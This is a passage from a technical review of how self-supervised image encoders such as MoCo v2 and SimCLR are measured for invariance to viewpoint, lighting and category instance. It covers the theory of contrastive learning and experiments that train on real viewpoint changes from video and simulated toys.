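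Its appendix gives two further measures, uniformity and alignment. Uniformity describes how widely the representations of different images spread out. On ImageNet photographs, the four trained networks scored between 3.6 and 4.0. The usual formula has a limit of about 4, which corresponds to unrelated images being roughly at right angles. The encoders therefore kept different ImageNet photographs well apart, but the appendix doesn't report uniformity for ALOI. Alignment agrees with cosine similarity on every collection because it equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. For ALOI viewpoint, the supervised network's alignment of 0.72 is $2 - 2 \times 0.64$, and MoCo v2's 0.46 is $2 - 2 \times 0.77$.

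The definition of the target could also contribute to the disagreement. The RIS probably treated each ALOI object as its own class, in which case confusing two similar cups lowered a unit's score. Average similarity does not account for such confusions.

The two MoCo v2 networks may also differ. Ericsson and colleagues trained theirs for 200 passes through ImageNet, and many of its invariances were still rising at the end. The 2020 paper doesn't state a training length. Such differences could matter, because training on all of ImageNet instead of a tenth of it raised MoCo v2's viewpoint RIS by 4.7 points, slightly more than the supervised network's lead.

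Chance differences between training runs seem a less likely cause. Quiroga and colleagues found that the invariance inside a network depended on the dataset and the transformation, but hardly on the network's random starting weights. However, they tested convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, using transformations such as rotating and scaling the whole picture. Settling the matter would require computing both scores, and the similarity between objects, for the same encoders on the same photographs.

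### Untrained networks and floor effects

Some of the similarity between an encoder's representations is there before training. On ALOI, the untrained network scored 0.48 for viewpoint and 0.90 for the colour of light. On pairs of blurred and sharp photographs, it scored 0.91, higher than the supervised network (0.89) and MoCo v2 (0.90). A similarity of 0.90 would therefore be a strong result for viewpoint, but it would not show that an encoder had learned invariance to the colour of light.

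One remedy is to calculate how much of the gap between the untrained network and full invariance an encoder closes. This is $(s-r)/(1-r)$, where $s$ is the encoder's similarity and $r$ is the untrained network's. For viewpoint on ALOI, the supervised network closes 31% of the gap and MoCo v2 closes 56%. This makes different rows easier to compare, but it can't resolve the conflict with the RIS, because every encoder has the same baseline and so their order doesn't change. Correcting for the similarity between objects can change the order, because that similarity has to be measured separately for each encoder.

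Untrained networks can also seem invariant because their outputs hardly change from image to image. In Kvinge and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images, untrained networks had much less invariant representations than trained ones, but their final outputs, the probabilities for each class, were far more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network gives nearly the same probabilities for any image. Their measure would count this as invariance because, for this layer, it doesn't divide by the difference between images.

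Accuracy has a similar floor, which is 5% for guessing on a test with 20 equally common categories. Suppose a weak encoder's accuracy on such a test falls from 30% on familiar views to 25% on new ones, and a strong encoder's falls from 90% to 75%. The weak encoder has a smaller generalisation gap, 5 points against 15, but it loses a larger share of its accuracy above guessing, 20% against about 18%. Papers that report only the gap can therefore make a weak encoder look robust.

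### Accuracy and nearest neighbours

Linear-probe accuracy measures something that users of an encoder want. A researcher trains the probe on some views, tests it on others and reports the difference in accuracy. But the result depends on both the encoder and the probe. Kvinge and colleagues prove that any classifier built on an exactly invariant encoder is also invariant, but that a classifier can be invariant even when its encoder isn't. For example, a probe that gives zero weight to the features that encode pose has no accuracy gap, even though the representation changes whenever the object turns.

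An encoder can therefore keep pose information and still show a small gap. A large gap is also ambiguous, because a probe trained only on front views may have learned to rely on pose even if the encoder represents the category well.

Nearest-neighbour measures need no trained classifier. They find the images with the most similar representations, so other objects enter the comparison automatically. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) applies this to a robot's camera images. It takes 500 moments from each of 25 viewpoints, finds the 50 nearest neighbours of each moment, and computes the entropy of the viewpoints among them, which is highest when all 25 are equally common. An encoder that mapped all images to nearly the same point could also mix the viewpoints thoroughly. To distinguish this loss of information from useful invariance, the paper adds a second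 entropy, over ten clusters of the robot's actions, which should be low if neighbours still lead to similar actions.

Ericsson and colleagues also ran a neighbour test, but only on artificial alterations. They made ten altered copies of each photograph and looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each copy. They call the result a "confusion ratio", although higher values appear to mean less confusion. The Appearance model scored 0.90 on the alterations it was trained on, the maximum possible if only nine of the ten neighbours can come from the same photograph. On crops and flips, the supervised network and MoCo v2 both scored 0.86. With the full set of augmentations, MoCo v2 scored 0.84 and the supervised network 0.69. Repeating this test with ALOI's viewpoints would show whether MoCo v2's higher similarity helps it find the right object.

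The contrastive loss can serve as a measure of invariance. *Masked Swingers* (2026), which adapts masked autoencoders to learn from augmented images, computes it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. For each photograph, the match is another augmented version of it, and the negatives are the other 49,999 photographs. One variant of the new method averaged 7.1 over its training settings, while earlier masked autoencoders averaged 10.4. The loss would be $\ln 50{,}000$, about 10.8, if all candidates were equally similar, so the earlier autoencoders did little better than guessing.

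The views in what the paper calls "view invariance" are augmentations of one photograph, not new camera positions. The loss can be low either because the encoder places matching views close together or because it places other photographs far away. This helps explain why the loss correlated closely with performance on later tasks, which also require the encoder to tell images apart.

### Predicting the angle

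Another approach is to train a small model to predict the viewing angle from the representation. Success shows that the representation contains information about the angle, but not how much of the representation that information occupies. High similarity between views therefore does not rule out accurate pose prediction. Two views could have a similarity of 0.99 and still reveal the angle precisely, if the remaining difference followed a regular pattern. The Spatial model comes close to this. It had the highest similarity across viewpoints, yet Ericsson and colleagues could still predict much of an object's rotation from the model's representations of rendered scenes.

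Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, shows a further problem. He rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor, and adjusted the camera so that the spheres' centres always fell on the same two pixels. The viewing direction then affected only cues such as apparent size, shading and shadows. He trained linear probes to predict the direction from the representations of eight frozen models, including DINOv2, CLIP and a masked autoencoder. For comparison, he trained a small network to predict it using only measurements of the objects and their shadows.

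At camera positions close to those used in training, the measurements worked as well as the representations. At positions far from them, the average error of the network that used measurements rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. With representations from seven of the eight models, the average error stayed between 6 and 8 degrees, and with those from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 it was 22. A pose test that uses the same range of cameras for training and testing therefore can't show whether an encoder represents direction in a general form or only contains information such as the size of a shadow. It can still show that the encoder isn't fully invariant, because an invariant representation would contain neither kind of information.

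Ding also measured how much of the representations' variation followed the viewing direction. He looked for a plane, shared by all scenes, in which the difference between the two spheres' representations moves around a circle as the direction changes. In DINOv2, such a plane accounted for close to 70% of the variation along a camera path. It accounted for less in the masked autoencoder, even though that model gave some of the most accurate predictions. With scans of real household objects, each pair of objects had its own plane, so the regularity didn't carry over between objects as it did with spheres.

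### Small and large camera movements

The average similarity over all pairs of views does not show at which angles an encoder's output changes. An encoder that stored only an object's angle, as a point on a circle, would appear almost perfectly invariant in a test of small movements. With 72 views taken five degrees apart, neighbouring views would have a similarity of $\cos 5°$, about 0.996. But opposite views would have a similarity of −1, and the average over all pairs would be about zero. Another encoder could have a high average and still change abruptly at one angle.

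Ericsson and colleagues' results differ in this way between small and large movements. On pairs of photographs from a stereo camera, whose two lenses sit side by side, MoCo v2 and the Spatial model both scored 0.94 and the supervised network scored 0.90. The stereo test alone would have hidden all of the Spatial model's advantage over MoCo v2 on ALOI's viewpoints and most of the supervised network's deficit.

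Reporting results separately for each size of movement avoids this. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) does this using MVImgNet, a collection of 6.5 million video frames of everyday objects. The paper estimates the camera's position for each frame and sorts the frames into seven groups by their angle from the first frame, from 0 to 90 degrees. The results can then show the angle at which an encoder starts to fail. The range stops at 90 degrees, so it doesn't cover opposite views, such as the front and back of a chair.

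Dividing the change in the representation by the size of the movement gives a rate, which is useful for a robot whose camera moves continuously. Like average similarity, this rate must be corrected for the distance between the representations of different objects. A change of 0.05 is small if different objects are 1.2 apart, but large if they are 0.06 apart.

### Which layer to measure

All of these measures depend on which layer a researcher applies them to. Kvinge and colleagues found that their ordinary networks didn't become more equivariant layer by layer during training. The networks' invariance seemed to arise in the final layers, so a measurement at an earlier layer would have missed it. In one of Ding's image generators, the plane for viewing direction was weak in the first five blocks of layers and appeared abruptly in the sixth. Ding chose the best layer for each model using separate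 validation scenes. This is fair for testing whether a model represents direction anywhere, but it would be misleading for an application that uses only the final output.

Contrastive networks also require a choice between measuring the encoder's output and the projection head's. Measuring at the head, where SimCLR lost almost all information about rotation, can make a contrastive network look much more invariant than the representation that later tasks use. A supervised network has no projection head, so a fair comparison uses the encoder's output for both. Ericsson and colleagues used the output of ResNet-50's last pooling layer for their recognition and pose tasks. Purushwalkam and Gupta don't say which layer they measured, so a difference in layers remains another possible cause of the ALOI conflict.

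## Whether separating every image also separates members of a category

SimCLR and MoCo treat photographs of two different chairs as negatives, so training pushes their representations apart. Yet a linear probe on MoCo v2's representations assigns about two thirds of ImageNet's test photographs to the right one of 1,000 categories. Purushwalkam and Gupta attributed MoCo v2's lower category-instance score to instance discrimination, which they said explicitly works against instance invariance. That may explain the low score, but it makes the probe's success harder to understand, because something must still keep chairs and tables on opposite sides of a boundary even if training pushes all the chairs apart.

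### How hard the loss pushes similar images apart

Suppose an image has similarity $s_+$ to its partner and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ to its negatives. The slope of the contrastive loss $\ell$ with respect to the similarity of one negative is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

All negatives share a denominator, so the push on negative $k$, with similarity $s_k$, is proportional to $e^{s_k/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.2, the default that Van Gansbeke and colleagues kept for MoCo v2, a negative at similarity 0.8 is pushed about 20 times as hard as one at 0.2 ($e^{(0.8-0.2)/0.2} = e^3$). The ratio is about 400 at a temperature of 0.1 and 3.3 at 0.5.

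These ratios compare gradients with respect to the similarity. Gradients with respect to the representation differ less, because slightly rotating one of two nearly parallel vectors hardly changes their cosine. At a temperature of 0.2, this reduces the ratio from 20 to about 12. Training still pushes hardest on the negatives whose representations are most similar to that of the image being compared, and many of those will show the same kind of object.

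However, such negatives are rare. If SimCLR's 4,096 photographs were spread evenly over 1,000 categories, each photograph would share its category with about four others, which supply eight of its 8,190 negatives. Suppose those eight have a similarity of 0.8 and the rest 0.2. At a temperature of 0.2, the eight receive 1.9% of the total push, and at 0.1 they receive 28%. Most of the push therefore still separates different categories, although lowering the temperature greatly increases the share that separates members of the same category.

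### Class collision

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) studied this conflict before SimCLR and MoCo appeared. It uses the term "class collision" for a negative that comes from the same category as the positive pair. Its model assumes hidden categories, or latent classes. Training picks a class at random and draws both members of the positive pair from it independently, so a pair could show two different chairs. It then picks a class again at random for each negative.

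With a single negative, let $q$ be the probability that its class matches the pair's. The average loss is then

$$L = q\,L_{\text{same}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{different}}$$

When all three images show chairs, the lowest average loss an encoder can get is 1, which it gets by representing them all the same way. An encoder that spreads chairs out can have a much higher loss. Arora and colleagues prove that the loss on later classification tasks is at most $L_{\text{different}}$ plus a term for the spread within classes and another for the limited sample. The weight on the spread is proportional to $q/(1-q)$, which is 1/999 for 1,000 equally common classes and 1 for two.

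They also show that collisions can make training prefer a useless encoder. Suppose an encoder places chairs at $(1, r)$ and $(1, -r)$ and tables at $(-1, r)$ and $(-1, -r)$. A classifier that compares each image with the average chair and the average table makes no mistakes for any $r$. With the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - f(x) \cdot (f(x^+) - f(x^-)))$, the average contrastive loss is 0.75 for $r = 1$ and 2.25 for $r = 2$. An encoder that maps every image to the origin has a loss of 1. If training had to choose between the two encoders, it would choose the useless one at $r = 2$, because the other spreads each category too widely.

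The theory implied that too many negatives could do harm, because more negatives mean more collisions. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on small photographs and on sentences from Wikipedia, extra negatives stopped helping after a point. But SimCLR later did well with thousands of negatives.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, argue that the collision penalty came from the earlier method of proof. An ordinary classifier's loss compares an image with every category, including the right one. A large random set of negatives approximates that comparison, but to be accurate it must include some images from the right category. If the members of a pair are independent given their category, the classification loss exceeds the contrastive loss by at most $e/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ negatives, once both losses are on the same scale. This bound is 1.36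 for four negatives and 0.03 for 8,190. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from choosing negatives more carefully.

*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) also suggests that collisions matter little in this idealised setting, since its results hold with minor adjustments when negatives never share the pair's category. However, its proofs assume that the encoder can be any function of bounded size, which is not true of a real network.

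The weak point in this reassurance is the assumption that two crops of one photograph are independent once we know their class. Two crops of a chair also share the same wood, wallpaper and lighting. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) suggests that the assumption is still plausible if the latent classes are narrower than the labels, such as a specific type of car. The guarantee then covers only those narrower classes, so it could explain why office chairs end up near other office chairs, but not why they should end up near wooden ones.

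*Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how contrastive learning can fail without independence. If the augmentations are so weak that no altered copy of one photograph matches a copy of another, an encoder could give all copies of a photograph the same representation and scatter the representations of different photographs at random over a sphere. This would minimise the contrastive loss, but with enough photographs, a classifier using these representations would do hardly better than guessing. Separating every image is therefore not enough to produce categories, even when the encoder is also invariant to the augmentations.

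### Crops that could come from either chair

Wang and colleagues' answer relies on the same kind of links between photographs as the argument from scale. Photographs of two different cars can look almost identical when cropped to a wheel, so matching the crops within each photograph also brings the representations of the two photographs closer together.

To make this precise, Wang and colleagues define an augmentation graph. Each photograph is a point, and a line joins two photographs if some alteration of one gives exactly the same image as some alteration of the other. They then assume three things:

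- Both members of a positive pair always belong to the same category.
- Within each category, a path of lines connects every photograph to every other.
- Training gives both members of every positive pair exactly the same representation.

Under these assumptions, all photographs in a category end up with the same representation, which would be complete category-instance invariance. The gap between the contrastive loss and the classification loss also shrinks towards a constant as negatives are added.

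A small example shows what the second assumption does. Suppose there are photographs of a dining chair, a rocking chair, an office chair and a gaming chair, with these overlaps:

- The dining chair and the rocking chair share a crop of wooden spindles.
- The rocking chair and the office chair share a crop of a padded armrest.
- The office chair and the gaming chair share a crop of castors.

The dining chair and the gaming chair have no crop in common, but a path through four photographs connects them. If training gives all crops of each photograph the same representation, all four chairs must have the same representation, because neighboring photographs on the path share crops. If two crops of one photograph can still be up to 0.1 apart, crops of the dining chair and the gaming chair can be at most 0.4 apart, or 0.1 for each photograph on the path. (Opposite points on the sphere are 2 apart.)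 Zhang, Wang and Wang include this effect in their bound, which gets weaker as the paths get longer.

If the rocking chair had no padded armrests, the chairs would split into a wooden pair and a wheeled pair, and the argument would not imply that the two pairs are close to each other. The office chair could end up nearer to a table than to the dining chair.

Too much overlap is also a problem. If the dining chair and a table share a close-up of a plain wooden leg, the path continues to the tables. Perfect matching would then give chairs and tables the same representation, and no classifier could tell them apart. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of failure in a simulation with points on a sphere. The categories stayed mixed without augmentation, separated at an augmentation radius of 0.1, and mixed again at 1.5. They also predict that weaker augmentation is enough to connect larger datasets,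 which fits the rise in MoCo v2's instance score with more training photographs.

### When a category stays in several pieces

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for the case in which a category does not connect. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021), the points of the graph are the altered images themselves. The weight of the line between two of them is the probability that a random photograph would produce both as a pair. Their loss is

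$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term of the loss pulls the embeddings of paired images together, and the second pushes those of unrelated images towards right angles. Minimising the loss is equivalent, up to changes that don't affect a linear probe, to finding the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised weight matrix. These eigenvectors vary least between strongly linked images, so they reveal the graph's clusters.

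The guarantee requires that a classifier can recover the category from an altered image with a small error $\alpha$, which means that few links cross between categories. The graph must also fall into at most $m$ clusters that are hard to split further. Let $\rho$ be the largest fraction such that, however the graph is cut into $m+1$ parts, some part loses at least a fraction $\rho$ of its links. If the representation has more than $2m$ dimensions and the network can represent the best solution, the linear-probe error is at most on the order of $\alpha/\rho^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

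A category may consist of several of these clusters. Suppose wooden chairs, wheeled chairs and tables form three clusters, which the encoder represents as $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The similarity between a wooden chair and a wheeled chair is 0, the same as between either of them and a table. Yet a linear probe can add the first two numbers, subtract the third, and classify the image as a chair if the result is positive. This probe would make no mistakes, even though the encoder has no invariance between the two types of chair.

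This resolves most of the puzzle, since overlapping crops can keep images of each type close together and a linear probe can then join the types. But because of the size requirement, a ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers are enough to guarantee that the probe works for at most 1,023 clusters, barely more than one for each ImageNet category. A probe may still work with more clusters.

The two theories also differ on which photographs have to overlap. Wang and colleagues assume that the training photographs form connected categories. HaoChen and colleagues point out that two photographs in a real training set almost never yield exactly the same altered image, so a graph of the training set would have almost no connections. Their graph instead covers every image that could occur, and they rely on the network to generalise from the training photographs to the rest. This is more realistic, but nobody can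 inspect such a graph directly.

Wang and colleagues instead estimated overlap by making several crops of each photograph and counting how often a crop's nearest neighbour came from a different photograph. They call this share the confusion ratio, and a higher value means more confusion, unlike in Ericsson and colleagues' test. With weak crops, the ratio started low and fell quickly to zero, and accuracy was poor. Accuracy was good with suitable crops, for which the ratio started higher and fell gradually to zero. This supports the idea that initial overlap helps.

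The final value of zero is evidence against the stronger conclusion that whole categories collapse to a point, because a crop's nearest neighbour came from the same photograph. If all chairs had the same representation, the nearest neighbour would usually come from another chair. The trained encoders therefore still distinguished individual photographs, even when a classifier could separate the categories well.

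### Which tasks survive training on single images

In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) ask which later tasks an encoder can support if both views in each training pair come from one image. In their model, a latent instance, such as a particular object or scene, produces an image, and two random alterations of that image form a pair. The label depends only on the instance and has two equally common values, such as "chair" and "not a chair".

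They start from the best possible guess at the label from a single view, $\eta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, where $Y$ is 1 or −1. They measure how much of this function a weighted sum of the encoder's $r$ numbers can reproduce, and call this the captured posterior energy, $B$. If $B$ is 0, the encoder has lost everything that a linear probe could use for the task. $B$ is 1 if the view fully determines the label and the encoder captures all of $\eta$.

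Their main result concerns a training objective that makes the two views agree while keeping the numbers in the representation uncorrelated and equally variable (whitening). The best encoder under this objective keeps the $r$ features that are most predictable from one view to the other. It preserves the information needed for a task to the extent that these features can reproduce $\eta$. If nearly all the usual crops of a photograph are enough to tell whether it shows a chair, the encoder is likely to keep that information. In one of their illustrations, an encoder trained on recoloured faces might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose hair colour.

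They also derive how much the members of a category can differ. Divide the variation within the two categories by the squared distance between their averages. Along the line that joins the averages, the result is

$$\tilde{V} = \frac{1-B}{2B}$$

and over all directions together it is $V = (r-B)/(2B)$. For $B = 0.95$ and $r = 64$, $\tilde{V}$ is 0.026 and $V$ is 33. Chairs hardly vary in the direction that separates them from other objects, but they vary enormously in the remaining directions. An encoder can therefore support nearly perfect classification without making chairs alike. Whitening partly forces this result, since it fixes the total variation, so the formulas show what is possible rather than how MoCo v2 behaves.

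Luthra and colleagues tested the theory mainly on CelebA, a set of face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. With a moderate number of features, $B$ was close to 1 for the most recoverable attributes, but the average over all 40 was lower. Because different people share these attributes, this is evidence that pairs made from single images can preserve what different instances have in common. For encoders trained on ImageNet, the theory's estimate of $B$ from the most stable features had a median error below 0.05.

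The theory has clear limits as an account of contrastive training. It assumes an ideal whitened solution, unlimited data and balanced two-way tasks. Imperfect training and tasks with more categories are left to future work. Its main objective also has no negatives, so the theory doesn't directly address how negatives push the representations of similar chairs apart. The tests used face attributes and simple rendered shapes rather than ordinary object categories.

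### Positive pairs from different photographs

Another remedy is to make some positive pairs out of two different objects. During training, Van Gansbeke and colleagues used the nearest neighbours of each image's representation as extra positives. The loss then pulls together two similar chairs that it would otherwise push apart especially strongly. NNCLR, another method from 2021, also uses nearest-neighbour positives.

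Van Gansbeke and colleagues trained on COCO and added the neighbours after several other changes, including small extra crops and stronger augmentation. The table gives linear-probe results for the first three tests and a segmentation score for the last.

| Test | MoCo v2 | With the other changes | With neighbours as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC objects | 76.1 | 83.7 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet | 49.3 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
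| Places | 45.1 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| Indoor scenes | 38.2 | 40.0 | 40.9 |

Neighbours improved every score, but by at most 1.4 points. Most of the improvement over MoCo v2 came from the other changes, which still took both views from one photograph. The small gain may partly reflect the order of the changes, since stronger cropping already creates more overlap. It may also reflect the choice of neighbours, because the encoder can only find chairs it already represents as similar. An office chair's neighbours are therefore likely to be other office chairs, and wooden chairs stay as far away as before.

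A wrong neighbour links two categories, like the shared table leg in the example. Zhang, Wang and Wang's bound includes a term $4\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of positive pairs whose members belong to different categories. This term is 0.4 if 1% of pairs are wrong and 1.26 if 10% are wrong, compared with 0.03 for the error from using 8,190 negatives. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that a few wrong positives can matter more than many colliding negatives.

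Clustering methods group images with similar representations and use the groups as a training target. This can link many more photographs than a few neighbours can, but it also links a misplaced image to every other image in its group. If a group contains eight chairs and two tables, a fifth of its members are misplaced, but 16 of its 45 possible pairs, or 36%, join a chair to a table.

Supervised contrastive learning uses human labels to choose the positives, so it can pair a wooden chair with an office chair even if they look very different. This avoids wrong neighbours, apart from labelling errors, but gives up the main advantage of self-supervised training. It can also hurt tasks that depend on telling members of a category apart. An encoder trained to match two different chairs may discard the details needed to recognise a particular person's chair, much as the standard methods that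 Zhang and colleagues tested on videos lost information about acceleration.

### What a linear probe hides when labels are scarce

Pairing different members of a category doesn't guarantee a good representation either. Arora and colleagues trained a contrastive encoder on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, using the labels to draw both members of each pair from one category. They assigned each test image to the category whose average representation was nearest. The contrastive encoder reached 92.0% accuracy when choosing between two categories, and a supervised encoder reached 95.9%. The scores were 25.0% and 67.3% when choosing among all 100 categories, with each average taken from only five labelled images.

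The contrastive encoder was trained with only four negatives per pair, so a better method might have scored much higher. The results still show that two encoders can look similar on an easy test but differ on a harder one. Contrastive training did help when both methods had only about 50 labelled images per category. The contrastive encoder then beat a network trained only on those images by almost four points on the 100-way task, although its own training pairs had relied on labels.

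Luthra and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the same kind of classifier with $m$ labelled examples per category:

$$\text{error} \le 1 - B + \frac{r-B}{m} + \frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}$$

The middle term reflects how hard it is to estimate an average when the members of a category vary in many directions. With $B = 0.95$ and $r = 64$, the bound drops below 50%, the error rate of guessing, only at about 140 examples per category. In the paper's tests, the actual error was always lower than the bound and, like the bound, fell as the number of examples grew.

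Linear separability therefore doesn't amount to category-instance invariance. It requires only that some weighted sum of the representation's values separates chairs from everything else, and a probe with many labels can find a sum that groups types of chair the encoder represents differently. With few labels, the probe may never see some of the types. Suppose chairs come in ten equally common types that the encoder represents as unrelated. One labelled chair covers the type that makes up 10% of all chairs, five cover 41% on average, and 30 cover 96%. Real types overlap more than this, so having few labels should reduce accuracy less in practice. A linear probe on ImageNet learns from about 1,280 photographs per category, enough to cover almost every common type, so it can score well whether or not the encoder represents those types alike.

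## Whether training on real viewpoint changes helps, and for which objects

If encoders handle new viewpoints badly because their training pairs never include a change of viewpoint, training on pairs that show the same object from different viewpoints should help. Purushwalkam and Gupta tested this in 2020 with video, and later studies have used toys, household objects and 3D models. Most found some benefit. It is less clear whether the benefit extends to objects shown from only one viewpoint in training, which matters because no dataset shows every object from every side.

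### Pairs of video frames

Purushwalkam and Gupta took their pairs from TrackingNet, a dataset of about 30,000 object-tracking videos. They cut four 60-frame clips from each video and paired frames that were at least 40 frames apart. At 30 frames per second, 40 frames is a little over a second, which is long enough for a dog to turn its head but rarely long enough to show the back of an object first seen from the front.

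The baseline was a MoCo v2 encoder trained on 118,000 single frames, each matched with an altered copy of itself. A second encoder was trained on 118,000 pairs of frames. Both kept the standard augmentations, so the second encoder had to match a recoloured crop of one frame with a recoloured crop of the other. The experiment therefore tests whether real changes add something to artificial ones, but it can't show whether real changes could replace them.

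A third encoder was trained on pairs of regions as well as whole frames. An existing program proposed up to 300 regions per frame that might contain an object. The baseline encoder then linked each region to similar ones in later frames, and regions joined by a strong enough chain became a positive pair. The fourth encoder used object tracks drawn by human annotators.

The table gives invariance scores for the ten best units per class, and the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet.

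| Training pairs | Viewpoint | Direction of light | Occlusion | Category instance | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one frame | 81.6 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 43.8 | 30.3 |
| Two frames | 83.9 | 84.5 | 79.9 | 43.0 | 29.3 |
| Two frames and tracked regions | 85.0 | 88.3 | 83.3 | 48.8 | 36.5 |
| Two frames and annotated tracks | 84.8 | 88.3 | 81.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison. Pairing frames raised the scores for viewpoint and direction of light by 2.3 points each, while the instance score fell slightly. This fits the view that encoders learn invariance only to what differs between paired images, because viewpoint and light change within a video, but one chair isn't replaced by another. Purushwalkam and Gupta also attribute the drop to training on whole frames, from which an encoder learns about scenes rather than single objects, as in the example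 of the couch and the refrigerator.

The fit isn't perfect, since the occlusion score dropped by 1.8 points even though objects in videos also pass behind one another. The 118,000 pairs may also have contained up to twice as many distinct frames as the baseline's training data, which could explain some of the viewpoint gain.

Adding tracked regions raised the viewpoint score by only another 1.1 points but the instance score by 5.8. The pairs still didn't link different chairs, so the instance gain must have come from something else, probably that regions tend to centre on one object, as the cut-out COCO objects did in the same paper. The probe's accuracy rose by seven points in the same step, and the invariance score partly measures how well units separate categories. An encoder trained on regions from single frames would have shown what tracking contributed, but the paper doesn't include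 one.

The result for viewpoint is still encouraging. The region-trained encoder scored 4.6 points higher than MoCo v2 trained on a tenth of ImageNet, a set of similar size, and almost as high as MoCo v2 trained on all of it. Training on a second or so of real movement seems to have helped with viewpoint about as much as training on ten times as many photographs. The extra photographs helped far more than movement did with category instance, where the region-trained encoder scored almost 14 points below the full ImageNet encoder.

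### Toys turned in the hand

An infant who turns a toy over sees much larger changes of viewpoint than most video clips contain. *Time to augment self-supervised visual representation learning* (Aubret, Ernst and colleagues, 2022) simulated this kind of play with a library of about 4,000 toy models in 105 categories. In one simulation, an agent plays with textured toys in a furnished house. In the other, the toys are plain grey and the background is blank, so an encoder can use only shape. The paper also used two collections of real first-person video, ToyBox (360 objects in 12 categories) and CORe50 (50 objects in 10 categories).

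They trained three versions of each encoder. The first matched each image with an artificially altered copy, the second with the next view in the sequence, and the third with an artificially altered copy of that next view. All three used the same number of pairs and, with one small exception in the grey-toy simulation, the same source images, which avoids the extra frames that complicate the TrackingNet result. They then tested a linear classifier on identifying the categories of toys that the encoder hadn't seen. The table shows its accuracy for SimCLR, in percent.

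| Test | Altered copies | Next view | Next view, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnished house | 32.8 | 36.9 | 53.7 |
| Grey toys | 52.7 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| ToyBox | 31.3 | 18.9 | 37.8 |
| CORe50 | 54.4 | 44.9 | 61.0 |

Combining real and artificial changes worked best in all four tests, as it did with VICReg. With BYOL, a self-distillation method related to DINO, the combination did best in every test except the grey toys, where it scored 53.6% and the next view alone scored 57.0%. With all three methods, the combination beat altered copies alone in every test, by 3.7 to 26.6 points. On real video, though, matching successive views without artificial alteration did much worse than the usual training. Aubret and colleagues suspect this is because a toy keeps its colours as it turns, so an encoder can match views by colour alone, as it can with crops.

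Viewpoint accounts for only part of the 21-point gain in the furnished house. The agent there carried each toy to a different place or room at every step, so paired images also differed in background. When the agent moved more often, the encoder got better at recognising toys and worse at identifying the background. The grey toys have nothing around them, so their 9.4-point gain from the combination is a better estimate of what turning an object contributes.

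Turning the grey toys faster, so that paired views were further apart, steadily improved category recognition but made individual toys harder to recognise. Aubret and colleagues explain that matching very different views makes an encoder drop details specific to one object and keep the general shape it shares with others in its category. Training on real viewpoint pairs can therefore help an encoder group different objects of the same category, even though each pair shows only one object.

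Aubret and colleagues also tested whether the encoder infers an object's full shape from a single view. They trained a separate classifier for each of six orientations, tested each on new toys in the same orientation, and combined the six predictions by voting. Voting greatly improved results for the encoder trained on altered copies, but not for the one trained with real views. They conclude that the second encoder already infers the three-dimensional shape from one view. A simpler possibility is that it gives all six views of a toy nearly the same representation, so the six classifiers tend to make the same mistakes and a vote can't correct them.

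### When the classifier has already seen every side

Two years later, the same group reported a less favourable result in *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects* (Aubret, Teulière and Triesch, 2024). They recorded 3,574 of the toy models at every two degrees of a full turn, giving 180 images per toy. They also used CO3D, which has 19,000 videos filmed by people walking around an object, and MVImgNet, which has about 219,000. They trained all encoders with the standard augmentations. Some encoders learned to match altered copies of one image, and others learned to match altered images of the same object from two random viewpoints.

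In the table, "all views" means the linear classifier trained on every available view of the training objects, and "one view" means it trained on a single image of each object. The figures are percent accuracies on new objects for encoders that use VICReg.

| Training pairs | Toys, all views | Toys, one view | CO3D, all views | CO3D, one view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one image | 69.8 | 63.5 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
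| Two viewpoints | 67.2 | 63.7 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Two viewpoints and the movement | 70.8 | 65.4 | 80.6 | 76.3 |

Pairing real viewpoints lowered VICReg's accuracy when the classifier trained on all views, and made almost no difference when it trained on one view of each object. In the one-view test, however, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.8% on the toys and from 74.8% to 76.2% on CO3D. Aubret and colleagues had expected this test to favour pairs of viewpoints. A classifier trained on 180 views of each toy can itself learn to ignore pose, whereas one trained on a single view of each toy depends on the encoder's invariance.

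This explains only part of the difference from the 2022 results, since the earlier classifiers weren't limited to one view per toy either. The earlier simulations used a simpler network, and its largest gain also involved changes of background. The grey toys may also have needed real views more, because without colours or markings, little connects one side of a toy with another.

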